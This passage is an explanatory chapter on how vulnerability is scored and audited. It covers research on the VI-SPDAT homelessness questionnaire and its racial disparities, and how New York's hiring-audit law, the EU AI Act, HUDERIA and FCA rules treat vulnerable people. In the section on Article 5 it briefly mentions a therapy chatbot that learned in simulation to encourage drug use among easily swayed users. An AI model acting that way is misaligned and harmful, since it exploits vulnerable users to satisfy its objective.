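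## Studies of tools that score vulnerability

An auditor who wants to give extra weight to people with nobody else to turn to must first identify them. American homelessness services have faced a similar task for over a decade, and many have used a questionnaire called the Vulnerability Index–Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT). Agencies use it to allocate housing rather than to audit, and it contains no AI. But it is probably the longest-running large-scale attempt to score vulnerability, and researchers have studied it closely.

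### Seventeen points in seven minutes

Since 2012 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development has required communities that receive its homelessness funding to assess people in a standard way and help the most vulnerable first. The consultancy OrgCode and the non-profit Community Solutions created the VI-SPDAT in 2013. Petry, Hill and colleagues (2021), in *Associations Between the Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool and Returns*, trace part of this tool to an earlier index of homeless people's risk of dying early.

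OrgCode and Community Solutions' *Vulnerability Index* (2015) is the version for single adults. An interviewer, who needs no special training, asks questions with yes, no or one-word answers, usually in less than seven minutes. Scores run from 0 to 17. A person gets one point for being 60 or older, one for sleeping outdoors, and one for four or more contacts with emergency services in six months, including ambulance rides, nights in jail and conversations with the police. They also get points for problems such as debt, chronic illness, drug use and past abuse.

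The form recommends no housing for people who score 0 to 3 points. It recommends that those who score 4 to 7 be assessed for rapid rehousing, which pays rent for a limited time, and that those who score 8 or more be assessed for permanent supportive housing, a subsidised home with support services and no time limit.

Adding up points this way means choosing weights, though the form doesn't present this as a choice. A person gets one point for having no enjoyable activities planned and one point for being unable to wash or get food. Six questions about physical health together add at most one point, so a woman with heart disease scores the same as one who also has a physical disability and is pregnant. The answers don't show whether a friend or relative could take the person in. The score therefore reveals little about dependence in Daniel's sense.

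### Whether high scorers fare worse

If the score measures vulnerability, people with high scores should fare worse later unless they get help. Brown, Cummings and colleagues (2018) checked this in *Reliability and Validity of the Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT)*, using records of 1,495 people whom one Midwestern community had assessed between 2014 and 2016. Scores did not significantly predict who would return to homeless services, but the type of housing people received did.

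Petry and colleagues studied a larger sample, 11,036 single adults in 16 communities who had moved from the streets into some kind of housing, and reached the opposite conclusion about scores. Within a year, 33% of those who scored 8 or more had returned to homeless services, compared with 15% of those who scored 4 to 7. Each extra point was associated with 19% higher odds of returning.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Higher scores also went with more returns in the Midwestern data, but the trend was weak enough that it could be due to chance. A score can also look like a worse predictor than it is if an agency gives its best housing to the people with the highest scores, because fewer of them will then return. Petry and colleagues' figures fit this explanation. Among people who went to the same type of housing, each extra point went with 29% to 159% higher odds of returning,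 depending on the type, compared with 19% for the whole sample.

Returning to homeless services is also an odd measure of vulnerability. Petry and colleagues left out 868 people who had died and 880 who were in jail or prison, although part of the tool was first developed to predict early death.

Other checks were mostly discouraging. Petry and colleagues summarise a North Carolina study of 197 chronically homeless adults, in which VI-SPDAT answers corresponded only weakly to established measures of trauma, health and substance abuse. *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (2024) reports that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, analysed its own data in 2018 and found the tool poor at identifying the clients at greatest risk. The National Alliance to End Homelessness (2022) notes, however, that the youth version did predict returns. *The Reliability and Validity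 of the VI-Spdat* (Fackler and Cronley, 2025) reviewed nine studies and concluded that the tool lacked stability, reliability and validity. That may be slightly too harsh, given Petry and colleagues' results. The score seems to contain some information about who will struggle to stay housed, but too little to justify housing someone with nine points ahead of someone with eight.

### Lower scores for people of colour

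*Coordinated Entry Systems Racial Equity Analysis of Assessment Data* (Wilkey, Donegan and colleagues, 2019) compared the scores of 18,793 single adults in three communities in Oregon, Washington and Virginia. White people averaged 9.16 points and people of colour 8.71. White people also met the threshold for permanent supportive housing more often, at 63.4% compared with 57.9% of people of colour.

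White people had 32% higher odds of a high score than people of colour. Wilkey and colleagues misread this odds ratio when they describe people of colour as 32% less likely to get a high score, and later writers have repeated the figure. In fact, 57.9% of people of colour got a high score, compared with 63.4% of white people, which makes them about 9% less likely to get one. The category also combines groups with very different average scores. Native Americans averaged 10.83 points, more than any other group, and Black people averaged 8.39.

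The Markup's *L.A.'s Scoring System for Subsidized Housing* analysed more than 130,000 surveys from the Los Angeles area. In 2021, 67% of white people under 25 scored high enough for the top priority group, compared with 56% of Latino and 46% of Black people of that age. Among older adults, the shares were closer, at 39%, 35% and 33%. The effect of these gaps on who got housing is less clear. A 2018 report by the city and county's homelessness agency found Black people slightly overrepresented in its permanent housing programmes, but the agency's data could include people who had found homes on their own.

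A lower average score for Black people doesn't prove that the questionnaire is biased. Black people made up about 9% of Los Angeles County's population in 2022 but 30% of its homeless people. If discrimination and high rents push many fairly healthy Black people out of their homes, their average could be lower even on a perfect questionnaire. Unequal base rates cause the same difficulty when auditors compare selection rates. To distinguish bias from a real difference, researchers have to compare people whose needs are equal.

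Cronley (2022), in *Invisible intersectionality in measuring vulnerability among individuals experiencing homelessness*, expected Black women to score as the most vulnerable group. Instead, white women scored higher than Black women and higher than men of any race. Black and white women were about equally likely to have become homeless because of trauma or abuse, so the gap between them is harder to explain by a difference in circumstances, although trauma is only one kind of need.

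### Comparing people with equal need

The standard test for this kind of bias looks for differential item functioning, which occurs when people with equal need answer or score differently on a question because of their group. For each question, a researcher can fit an equation such as:

log-odds of scoring the point = a + b × need + c × group

Here "group" is, for example, 0 for white people and 1 for Black people. If the question works equally well for both, c is close to zero. If c is negative, Black people score the point less often than white people with the same need. Adding another term can test whether the gap grows with need.

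Measuring need is the hard part. Researchers often use the total score from the same questionnaire, which works if only one of many questions is flawed. But if Black clients hold back on every sensitive question, their totals fall too. The researcher then compares them with white clients who are actually less vulnerable, and most of the bias goes undetected. The test can also find bias where there is none, because two groups may be equally needy for different reasons, such as illness in one and violence in the other.

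In *Chronically Inaccurate?*, Rehn (2026) applied the test to the VI-SPDAT, a longer version called the SPDAT, and the family versions of both, using 57,767 records from Utah between 2014 and 2022. People of colour, men, older adults and veterans got lower scores than white people, women, younger adults and non-veterans. The result for older adults is surprising because the VI-SPDAT gives them a point for their age.

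Rehn also had evidence from outside the questionnaires that, among people who received no housing, people of colour had one of the highest rates of return to shelters despite their lower scores. This makes bias more likely but doesn't prove it, because landlords who turn away Black tenants would also cause more returns to shelters. The questionnaire has no question about landlords. Whether that omission is an error depends on whether the score is supposed to measure people's condition or their chances of finding a home.

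A biased score would also distort a vulnerability-weighted audit. Suppose the home-care agency wrongly cuts the hours of 40 wholly dependent people in each of groups A and B, and the auditor gives a cut a weight of five if the person is wholly dependent and one otherwise. Using a questionnaire, she identifies 32 of the 40 dependent people in A but only 20 of the 40 in B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
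| Dependent people with wrongful cuts | 40 | 40 |
| Recognised as dependent | 32 | 20 |
| Weighted total with perfect recognition | 200 | 200 |
| Weighted total the auditor calculates | 32 × 5 + 8 = 168 | 20 × 5 + 20 = 120 |

The harm to B is the same as the harm to A but looks 29% smaller. An agency trying to lower its total would also get more credit for sparing a dependent person in A than one in B, so weighting could shift mistakes onto B.

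The auditor therefore has to check the vulnerability score for group bias before she uses it. The most useful check is a parity metric, the share of truly dependent people in each group whom the questionnaire misses, which is 20% in A and 50% in B. Auditors would need such a metric to check vulnerability weights even if the weights were meant to replace parity metrics. To calculate this share, she needs a better measure of dependence for at least a sample of clients, probably from home visits.

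### What people tell a stranger

Some of the bias may arise in the interview. One VI-SPDAT question covers selling sex, running drugs, sharing needles and unprotected sex with strangers, and a yes to any earns a point. Wilkey and colleagues quote an assessor from a Minnesota study who thought some of the questions "even seem incriminating". Another assessor in that study said clients once had to appear free of problems to get into a programme, but now had to reveal their problems to get into the right one. Dennis Culhane, a professor of social policy, told The Markup that Black people may be more reluctant to describe their dealings with doctors and police.

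Chantel Jones, a Black woman who spent most of four years in a Los Angeles shelter, scored too low for housing the first time she took the vulnerability survey. After a couple of years she took it again with a case manager she trusted, and said more about her drinking and mental health. Her score went up, and about a year later she moved into a studio apartment. Because she had kept quiet about some of her problems the first time, her first score partly reflected how much she trusted the interviewer.

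When Jones asked her first case manager why she had scored too low, he didn't know. Case managers in Los Angeles were instructed not to volunteer the score or explain how it worked, so that people would not feel reduced to numbers. As a result, someone who hid her drinking out of shame could not know that hiding it might keep her from getting a home.

Explaining the score to everyone would be fairer to people like Jones, but it would also make exaggeration easier. Some case managers already exaggerate. Evelin Montoya, who matches homeless people with vacancies, told The Markup that some are "notorious for everybody on their caseload being a 17". The inflated scores put their clients ahead of people whose case managers follow the rules.

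A score goes out of date even if the answers behind it were honest. NLIHC's *Research Identifies Limitations to Reliability of Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tools* (2025), a housing advocacy group's summary of the Utah research on reliability, reports that two assessments agreed more closely when the same assessor did both. Agreement fell most when the second assessment came six months to a year after the first, although many services reassess people only once a year. Some of that fall probably reflects real changes in people's lives. Agreement also doesn't prove accuracy, since an assessor can underrate the same client twice.

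### Why communities gave it up

In December 2020, OrgCode's *The Time Seems Right* called for communities to phase out the VI-SPDAT and replace it with a tool designed for equity. In a later message, OrgCode agreed with critics that nobody had designed the VI-SPDAT with race or gender in mind. It said that whenever it tried to include race or gender among the criteria, lawyers or other advisers warned that this would violate fair housing law. It also complained that communities had treated a quick screening tool as a full assessment and let scores determine decisions they were only supposed to inform.

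This defence is partly fair. Petry and colleagues found that 99.5% of people who went into permanent supportive housing had scored at least 8, so communities seem to have followed the thresholds closely. But the thresholds were printed on the form, and the recommendation for anyone who scored below 4 was no housing, without further assessment. OrgCode concedes that giving the tool away without requiring training was "potentially a mistake". An auditor who publishes a vulnerability score should expect agencies to use it the same way, whatever caveats she attaches.

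Communities have moved away from the VI-SPDAT at different speeds. The Regional Task Force on Homelessness's *VI-SPDAT Messaging* (2025) shows that San Diego was still using the questionnaire in January 2025 as part of a larger assessment. In May 2025, the Ohio Balance of State Continuum of Care's *Common Assessment Tool Transition Announcement* (2025) announced a replacement meant to be more sensitive to trauma.

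The USC Center for AI in Society's *Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement* (2023) describes Los Angeles's three-year redesign of its triage tool. The researchers first surveyed 45 staff at 18 agencies. Only 13% thought the VI-SPDAT worked very well for white clients, and 6% thought so for Black clients. That gap is about three people, so the low ratings for every group are more informative than the difference between them.

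The researchers then looked for the questions that best predicted jail, hospital stays, psychiatric holds and death, and cut the questionnaire to 19 items. A community board, most of whose members had been homeless, reworded most of the items to make them clearer and less likely to revive trauma or a fear of stigma. Eighteen case managers tried the new version with 49 clients, who said they were comfortable with the wording. The pilot was too small to show whether the new scores are less biased. According to *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025), Los Angeles now uses a revised tool to decide who is eligible for housing and no longer ranks people by score.

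### Records in place of questions

In *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI*, Kuo, Jones and colleagues (2023) studied a US county that had replaced its questionnaire with an algorithm. The county had worried that the questionnaire was slow, inaccurate and liable to make people relive bad experiences. Instead of asking applicants questions, the algorithm uses government records to predict whether an applicant who stays homeless will, within a year, go to an emergency room more than four times, have a mental health hospital stay funded by Medicaid, or be booked into jail. It then gives the applicant a score from 1 to 10.

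Kuo and colleagues discussed the system one-to-one with county workers, service providers and people who were or had been homeless. They used unfinished comic strips to explain each stage of the design, so participants didn't need technical knowledge or strong reading skills. Participants criticised the system's overall aim as well as choices about the model, the data and how the county used the scores. If the researchers had asked only which groups deserved priority, participants would have had no chance to object to the aim.

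Records can also miss illness. A sick person who isn't enrolled in Medicaid will have no hospital stays paid for by Medicaid, and someone who avoids hospitals may look healthier than he is. The hospital score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied made a similar error by treating low spending as a sign of good health. The county lets workers use a questionnaire instead when an applicant has less than 90 days of records or when they think the score is wrong, but this depends on a worker noticing the problem.

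Applicants also have little chance to withhold information when a tool scores them from a database, whereas the VI-SPDAT's script tells people that they can skip any question.

An auditor who wants to compare error rates between vulnerable people and others needs similar information. Strümke, Slavkovik and Stachl (2023) explain in *Against Algorithmic Exploitation of Human Vulnerabilities* why ordinary group fairness methods are hard to apply here. The law usually defines a protected group, but many mental health conditions have no clear set of identifying features, and whether a condition makes someone vulnerable depends on the context. Poor impulse control, for example, matters a great deal in online gambling but very little in a music app. Existing methods for removing bias also work best on small differences between groups, so adjusting the proportions will not repair a system that targets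 mostly vulnerable people.

Strümke and colleagues consider it too risky to create datasets that label people as vulnerable, even for auditing, and suggest exploring synthetic data. Their caution makes sense for an advertising platform, which could use a list of depressed users to exploit them. It is less persuasive for home care, where the agency already knows who is paralysed and often who lives alone. Synthetic data also couldn't show an auditor which real clients lost hours of care.

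### The worst off and the most helped

Even a perfect measure of need would not settle who should get a scarce home, because the worst-off applicant may not be the one a home would help most. Suppose one applicant has a 90% chance of returning to the streets without supportive housing and a 60% chance with it, while another's chance would fall from 60% to 15%. The first is worse off, but housing would reduce the second's risk more, by 45 percentage points rather than 30.

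Petry and colleagues' data roughly indicate how often need and benefit diverge. The table shows the share of people who returned to homeless services within a year.

| Where people went | Scores of 4 to 7 | Scores of 8 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent supportive housing | 24.1% | 28.9% |
| Rapid rehousing | 14.7% | 56.2% |
| Living with family | 18.3% | 48.5% |
| Housing they found themselves | 15.6% | 58.0% |

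High scorers did much better in permanent supportive housing than anywhere else, and middle scorers did about as well with no public help. The 24.1% figure comes from only 29 people. On these figures, giving permanent housing to high scorers looks sensible by either standard. But agencies did not assign housing at random, and people who found their own housing may have differed in ways the score did not measure.

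The data can't show how much permanent supportive housing helped the highest scorers, because all 385 people with 14 points or more went into it. At each of these scores, at least half returned within a year. Without the housing, nearly all of them might have returned, or only slightly more than did.

The USC Center for AI in Society warns that fair prioritisation is not the same as fair allocation, because some people with low scores need permanent housing and some with high scores would manage with temporary help. Its researchers let each community decide which kind of fairness matters more.

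The choice is easier for an auditor of wrongful cuts, who wants to know how much worse off Daniel is because he lost four hours of help. That harm is the loss of the benefit those hours gave him. A general vulnerability score is a poor guide to it, because a client with many illnesses and a devoted family might score higher than Daniel and lose far less from the cut.

### Layers and situations

The bioethicist Florencia Luna describes vulnerability as "layers, not labels", which fits this point. In her account, people are vulnerable to something, in relation to someone, under certain conditions, rather than simply vulnerable or invulnerable. Each vulnerability is a layer that circumstances can add or remove. Daniel's paralysis makes him vulnerable to pressure sores, and living alone makes him vulnerable to a missed visit. A single score would merge these two layers, even though the second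 would mostly disappear if a friend moved in and the first would remain.

In *Situating Vulnerability*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to chatbots that act like caring companions. They object to rules that single out vulnerable groups, because no list of groups is complete, people's circumstances change, and the label can stigmatise. Users also learn what triggers restrictions and stop disclosing it. Xu and colleagues ask which rule should govern a chatbot's replies to a 78-year-old woman who lives alone, has heart failure and is grieving for her spouse. Applying the strictest rule would restrict her most because she has the most problems.

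One proposal would have designers assess vulnerable situations rather than vulnerable groups. A situation combines the user's condition, the subject of the conversation, the developing relationship and the product's design. The proposal distinguishes physical, emotional, cognitive, autonomy and relational vulnerability. If a user asks a chatbot to confirm that her neighbours are plotting against her, the chatbot should avoid endorsing the belief, which it can do without a diagnosis. The assessment should expire when the situation ends, so that nobody is permanently labelled vulnerable.

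Group membership keeps a smaller role. It can raise the starting level of protection but not decide the response. Xu and colleagues concede that for children it may be the only usable signal. They worry mainly that thousands of ordinary conversations, none of which would contain a warning sign, could teach a child what to expect from relationships before she can question those expectations.

Xu and colleagues report no test of this proposal. Two of its requirements are also in tension. They say that unhealthy attachment becomes visible only across many conversations, but a system that forgets its assessments would have difficulty detecting it. A chatbot that looks for signs of distress could also have the same problem as the VI-SPDAT, since people from different groups may express the same distress in different words. A test for differential item functioning would be suitable here too, with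 signs of distress in place of survey questions.

The idea is easier to use in an audit of home care, because an auditor who interviews a random sample of clients after a cut to their care doesn't have to classify anyone as vulnerable beforehand. Interviews won't work for clients who cannot answer, such as some people with advanced dementia. The auditor may have to start from the group they belong to, as with children.

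## What laws and audit standards ask about vulnerability

An auditor checking compliance with a law can seldom choose between interviewing clients and comparing groups, because the law determines what she must report. In New York City, she must report a parity metric. The European Union's AI Act mostly requires organisations to consider or describe the vulnerable people a system could affect. The Council of Europe's HUDERIA method and the rules of Britain's financial regulator go further by influencing how an organisation judges harm, but neither uses a vulnerability weight.

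### New York's impact ratio

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated tools in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the tools for bias within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the results on their websites.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) explains the required calculation with an example. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women, the selection rates are 50% and 40%. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group, so it is 1 for men and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for women. Auditors report these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median.

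An impact ratio based on the median score can fail to show a gap among the highest scorers. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and half of each group scores above the median. The impact ratio is 1 for both sexes, even if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers and all of them are men.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.3 has complied with it, although other discrimination law still applies. The ratio doesn't show whether the tool assessed candidates correctly or how rejection affected them. The law also doesn't require audits to cover age, disability or pregnancy, and Gerchick and colleagues cite research that attributes this partly to industry lobbying.

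### Audits that were hard to find

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and the required notices from 13. The others may not have broken the law, because employers have wide discretion over whether their tools are covered.

Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. None of these low ratios came from comparisons by sex alone. Wright and colleagues had found that 96% of the individual ratios in their smaller sample were above 0.8. The two findings are compatible because a single audit can contain dozens of ratios, and one low ratio is enough to include it in the 53%.

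Many of the ratios are also uncertain because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose that 20 more people had applied in the example above without stating their sex, and that all 20 were women. If the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 40/120, or 33%, and their impact ratio 0.67. If it advanced them all, the rate would be 60/120 and the ratio 1. Using this method, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. This is a worst case, since the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

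Some audits had little to do with the employer's own hiring. The law allows auditors to pool records from several employers, so an employer can rely on an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Auditors may also use test data when there are too few real records, and one audit used scores from a random number generator.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, mentions poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.

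New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a broader study of how algorithmic tools affect employees. The study could cover effects that an impact ratio omits, such as how an automated rating affects a worker who cannot afford to lose the job.

### Four provisions of the AI Act

The AI Act, which became law in 2024, mentions vulnerability or dependence in several places. The table covers three of them, along with a provision that requires organisations to assess who could be harmed.

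| Provision | Who must act | What they must do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(b) | Anyone who supplies or uses an AI system | Not exploit certain vulnerabilities | 2 February 2025 |
| Article 7 | The European Commission | Consider dependence and power when adding to the list of high-risk uses | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 9 | Developers of high-risk systems | Consider likely harm to children and, where appropriate, other vulnerable groups | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products |
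| Article 27 | Public bodies and some companies that use high-risk systems | Describe who could be harmed and how | 2 December 2027 |

The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July because technical standards and national oversight were behind schedule. Public authorities have longer to make older systems comply. If a home-care agency starts using its software in November 2027, it has until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless the software's design changes significantly before then.

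*Article 5* bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation" and distort their behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Like a harm floor, the ban applies whatever the averages are. But it doesn't cover a wrongful cut to Daniel's hours, because the cut hurts him without distorting his behaviour.

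The ban more closely fits the therapy chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained in simulation, which learned to encourage drug use among easily swayed users. The ban covers a system's effects as well as its objectives, so it can apply even though nobody designed the chatbot to exploit these users. However, gullibility is not one of the listed grounds, so a regulator would have to link it to the users' age, a disability or their circumstances.

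*Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that each case needs its own assessment. About a year after the bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced enforcement action. Companies may be obeying the bans, or authorities may not have started looking for violations.

### Dependence as a reason to regulate

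The wording closest to Goodin's argument is in *Article 7* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu). When the Commission considers adding a use of AI to the high-risk list, it must consider how far people depend on the outcome, particularly if it is "not reasonably possible to opt-out". It must also consider whether those people are in a weaker or more vulnerable position than the organisation using the system, how intense the harm could be, and whether anyone could easily reverse it. Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible.

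But the Commission applies these criteria to kinds of use, such as screening job applicants, not to individuals. The criteria could help put a use on the high-risk list, but they do not distinguish Ruth from Daniel once it is there. Article 7 also does not rank its 11 criteria, so one official could put dependence first and another the number of people affected, and both would be following the text.

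The Act's list already includes software that public authorities use to grant or reduce essential benefits and services, but the Arkansas formula would probably have fallen outside the Act. An AI system under the Act must infer how to produce its outputs, and the recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules written by people. A client who loses 20 hours of care is no better off because a person wrote the rules, so a law meant to protect people who depend on a service would have little reason to exclude such systems.

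### Duties to consider and describe

The European Commission's *Article 9* requires developers to manage the risks of a high-risk system throughout its life. They must "give consideration to whether" the system is likely to have an adverse impact on people under 18 and, as appropriate, other vulnerable groups. The article doesn't specify how much consideration is enough. It covers only risks that the developer can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, so it wouldn't cover a shortage of aides in Daniel's town. Developers must test the system against metrics and thresholds defined in advance, but they don't have to include a parity metric or separate results for vulnerable people.

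Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires the agency using the software to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. The agency must identify the people likely to be affected and the specific risks of harm to them, and say what it will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. It must then send the results to a supervisory authority.

An agency could write that the software affects "older and disabled people", or it could write that a wrongful cut in care might mean clients who live alone spend all day in bed. Both seem to fit the EU AI Act's wording, but only the second would help an auditor decide which errors to look for first. An impact assessment can also miss a group. Amsterdam assessed Smart Check's likely impact before the Act required it to, but its bias analysis overlooked parents.

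*Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* (Lasek-Markey and Hogan, 2025) examines whether these assessments protect people adequately, with particular attention to vulnerability and to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets a minimum for public bodies and that member states can require more. The Omnibus law has reduced the paperwork by letting an agency reuse relevant parts of its data protection assessment.

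The same law made parity audits easier by allowing more organisations, including those that use AI systems, to process sensitive data such as ethnicity or health when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. An agency could rely on this to compare error rates by ethnicity.

### Severity as a judgement in HUDERIA

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted HUDERIA in 2024 as voluntary guidance on assessing an AI system's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Assessors study the context, consult the people affected, assess each risk and plan how to reduce it. They consider how serious the harm would be, how many people it would affect, whether it could be reversed, and how likely it is.

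In this method, assessors consider vulnerability when they judge who could be harmed and how seriously, rather than scoring it separately. They can therefore grade Daniel's day in bed as worse than Ruth's lost hours, even though the software made the same mistake in both cases. They are less likely to count Daniel's dependence twice because they don't also multiply the grade by a vulnerability weight. But two teams could give different grades, and a reader who saw only the grade could not tell how much of it reflected his dependence.

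The Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, had earlier drafted a numerical version for the Council. Assessors gave a harm one to four points for gravity and between half a point and two points for the number of people affected, then added the two to get its severity. A catastrophic harm to a few people scored 4 + 0.5 = 4.5, and a minor harm to more than a million people scored 1 + 2 = 3. If the two were equally likely, the catastrophic harm ranked higher however many people suffered the minor one, whereas in a weighted total enough minor harms could outrank it. The scale was too coarse for an audit of home care because its lowest band for the number of people affected ran up to 10,000. It could not distinguish system X, which wrongly cut the hours of 20 wholly dependent clients, from system Y, which did the same to 80.

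### When half the population is vulnerable

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates banks, insurers and lenders, issued guidance on vulnerable customers in 2021. The guidance defines them as people whose personal circumstances make them especially susceptible to harm, particularly when a firm doesn't take appropriate care. These circumstances include poor health, a recent bereavement, little capacity to absorb a financial shock, and weak reading or digital skills.

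Since July 2023, the FCA's Consumer Duty has required firms to monitor their customers' outcomes and check whether some groups, including vulnerable customers, do worse than others. The duty applies whether a person or software makes the decision. This monitoring is a form of stratified reporting, and the duty shows that a regulator can require it across a whole industry without first agreeing on weights.

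In the FCA's 2024 survey, 49% of British adults had at least one characteristic of vulnerability. An average across a group that large can hide a much higher rate of harm among the people most at risk. Suppose a lender has 100,000 customers, and its software wrongly refuses help with repayments to 2% of the 51,000 who are not vulnerable. Among the 49,000 who are, it wrongly refuses 2% of 47,000 and 50% of the other 2,000, who have no savings and nobody to borrow from. The vulnerable group then has 940 + 1,000 = 1,940 wrongful refusals, a rate of about 4%. The lender would report rates of 2% and 4%, which would not show the 50% rate among those 2,000 customers.

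The broad definition is useful in design. If half of all customers may struggle with a complicated letter at some point, the lender should write a clearer letter for everyone, and nobody has to disclose a problem to benefit. It is much less useful for deciding which wrongful refusals to correct first. The FCA treats vulnerability as a spectrum, so a firm can set finer categories within the 49%, but it then has to decide which circumstances matter most.

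### What auditors can check

Laws may cover parity in audits and vulnerability in impact assessments partly because of what an auditor can certify. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) describes a "criterion audit", in which an independent auditor tests a system against published conditions. Each condition must be clear enough for the auditor to form an unambiguous opinion, and the audit ends in a result such as pass or fail. An impact assessment can instead end with an open list of risks. Several of the researchers worked for BABL AI, which conducted the audits for 16% of the New York reports that Gerchick and colleagues found. They know the work well but also have a commercial interest in it.

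An auditor can easily verify that an employer calculated its impact ratios, but would struggle to give an unambiguous opinion on whether an agency gave vulnerable clients enough consideration. Some duties to vulnerable people, however, are as easy to verify as a ratio. An auditor could check whether the agency published separate figures on wrongful cuts in hours for clients who live alone, or whether someone visited each of those clients before the agency reduced their hours.

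Lam and colleagues recommend that, for audits under New York's law, the organisation run the tests itself and the auditor check the evidence. They argue that an auditor who didn't run the tests can judge them more impartially. The drawback is that the auditor may never speak to anyone the tool rejected.

The people affected rarely choose the metric. New York's law sets it, the AI Act largely leaves it to developers, and Amsterdam's officials chose the false positive share. Auditors don't always consult affected people either. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) recommended involving those most likely to be harmed, which suggests that auditors weren't routinely doing so. Some of the 341 academic audits that Birhane and colleagues collected examined the people and institutions around a system, and one of these held workshops with families and front-line workers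 affected by child welfare algorithms. Across the field, however, it was fairly uncommon for an audit to lead to a redesign, a recall or a change in policy.

Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, propose four questions for every audit of a consequential system:

1. Who defined the problem, and what alternatives did they consider?
2. Who controls the data, the model and the contract?
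3. Who receives the benefits and who bears the errors, including the cost of delays and appeals?
4. Who can contest a decision, reach a responsible person and get a timely remedy?

In Arkansas, asking the fourth question would have exposed a serious problem, since senior officials could not explain the formula that clients were appealing against. If auditors asked the third, the audit would include the unpaid hours of Ruth's daughter. Ragnedda and Ruiu expect the objection that auditors should not make policy. They reply that choosing a system's objective is already a policy choice, and that the test only shows who made it. This is fair as long as the auditor reports the choice and leaves others to change it.

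They suggest adding the questions to existing procedures, for example by making consultation compulsory in the EU's assessment template for consequential public uses. The Act currently only encourages consultation where appropriate. The proposal is an opinion article and reports no trial. It also gives no way to compare Daniel's loss with Ruth's, but an auditor can test part of the fourth question without that comparison by recording how long correction takes for a sample of complaints.

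### From duties to protection

A law may require an employer to publish an impact ratio or an agency to describe the people at risk, but its text cannot show that anyone is safer as a result. The New York studies come closer because they examined what employers did, but they counted reports and ratios. They did not establish whether fewer applicants lost jobs they should have got, or what happened to those who did.

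The AI Act's staggered deadlines may offer a better test. From December 2027, some public agencies will have to assess new systems while others keep using older ones under the 2030 deadline. Researchers could compare how often each group wrongly cuts support for people who have no other help, and how quickly it corrects those mistakes. Newer software will differ in other ways, so the researchers would also need figures for both groups from before the duties begin.
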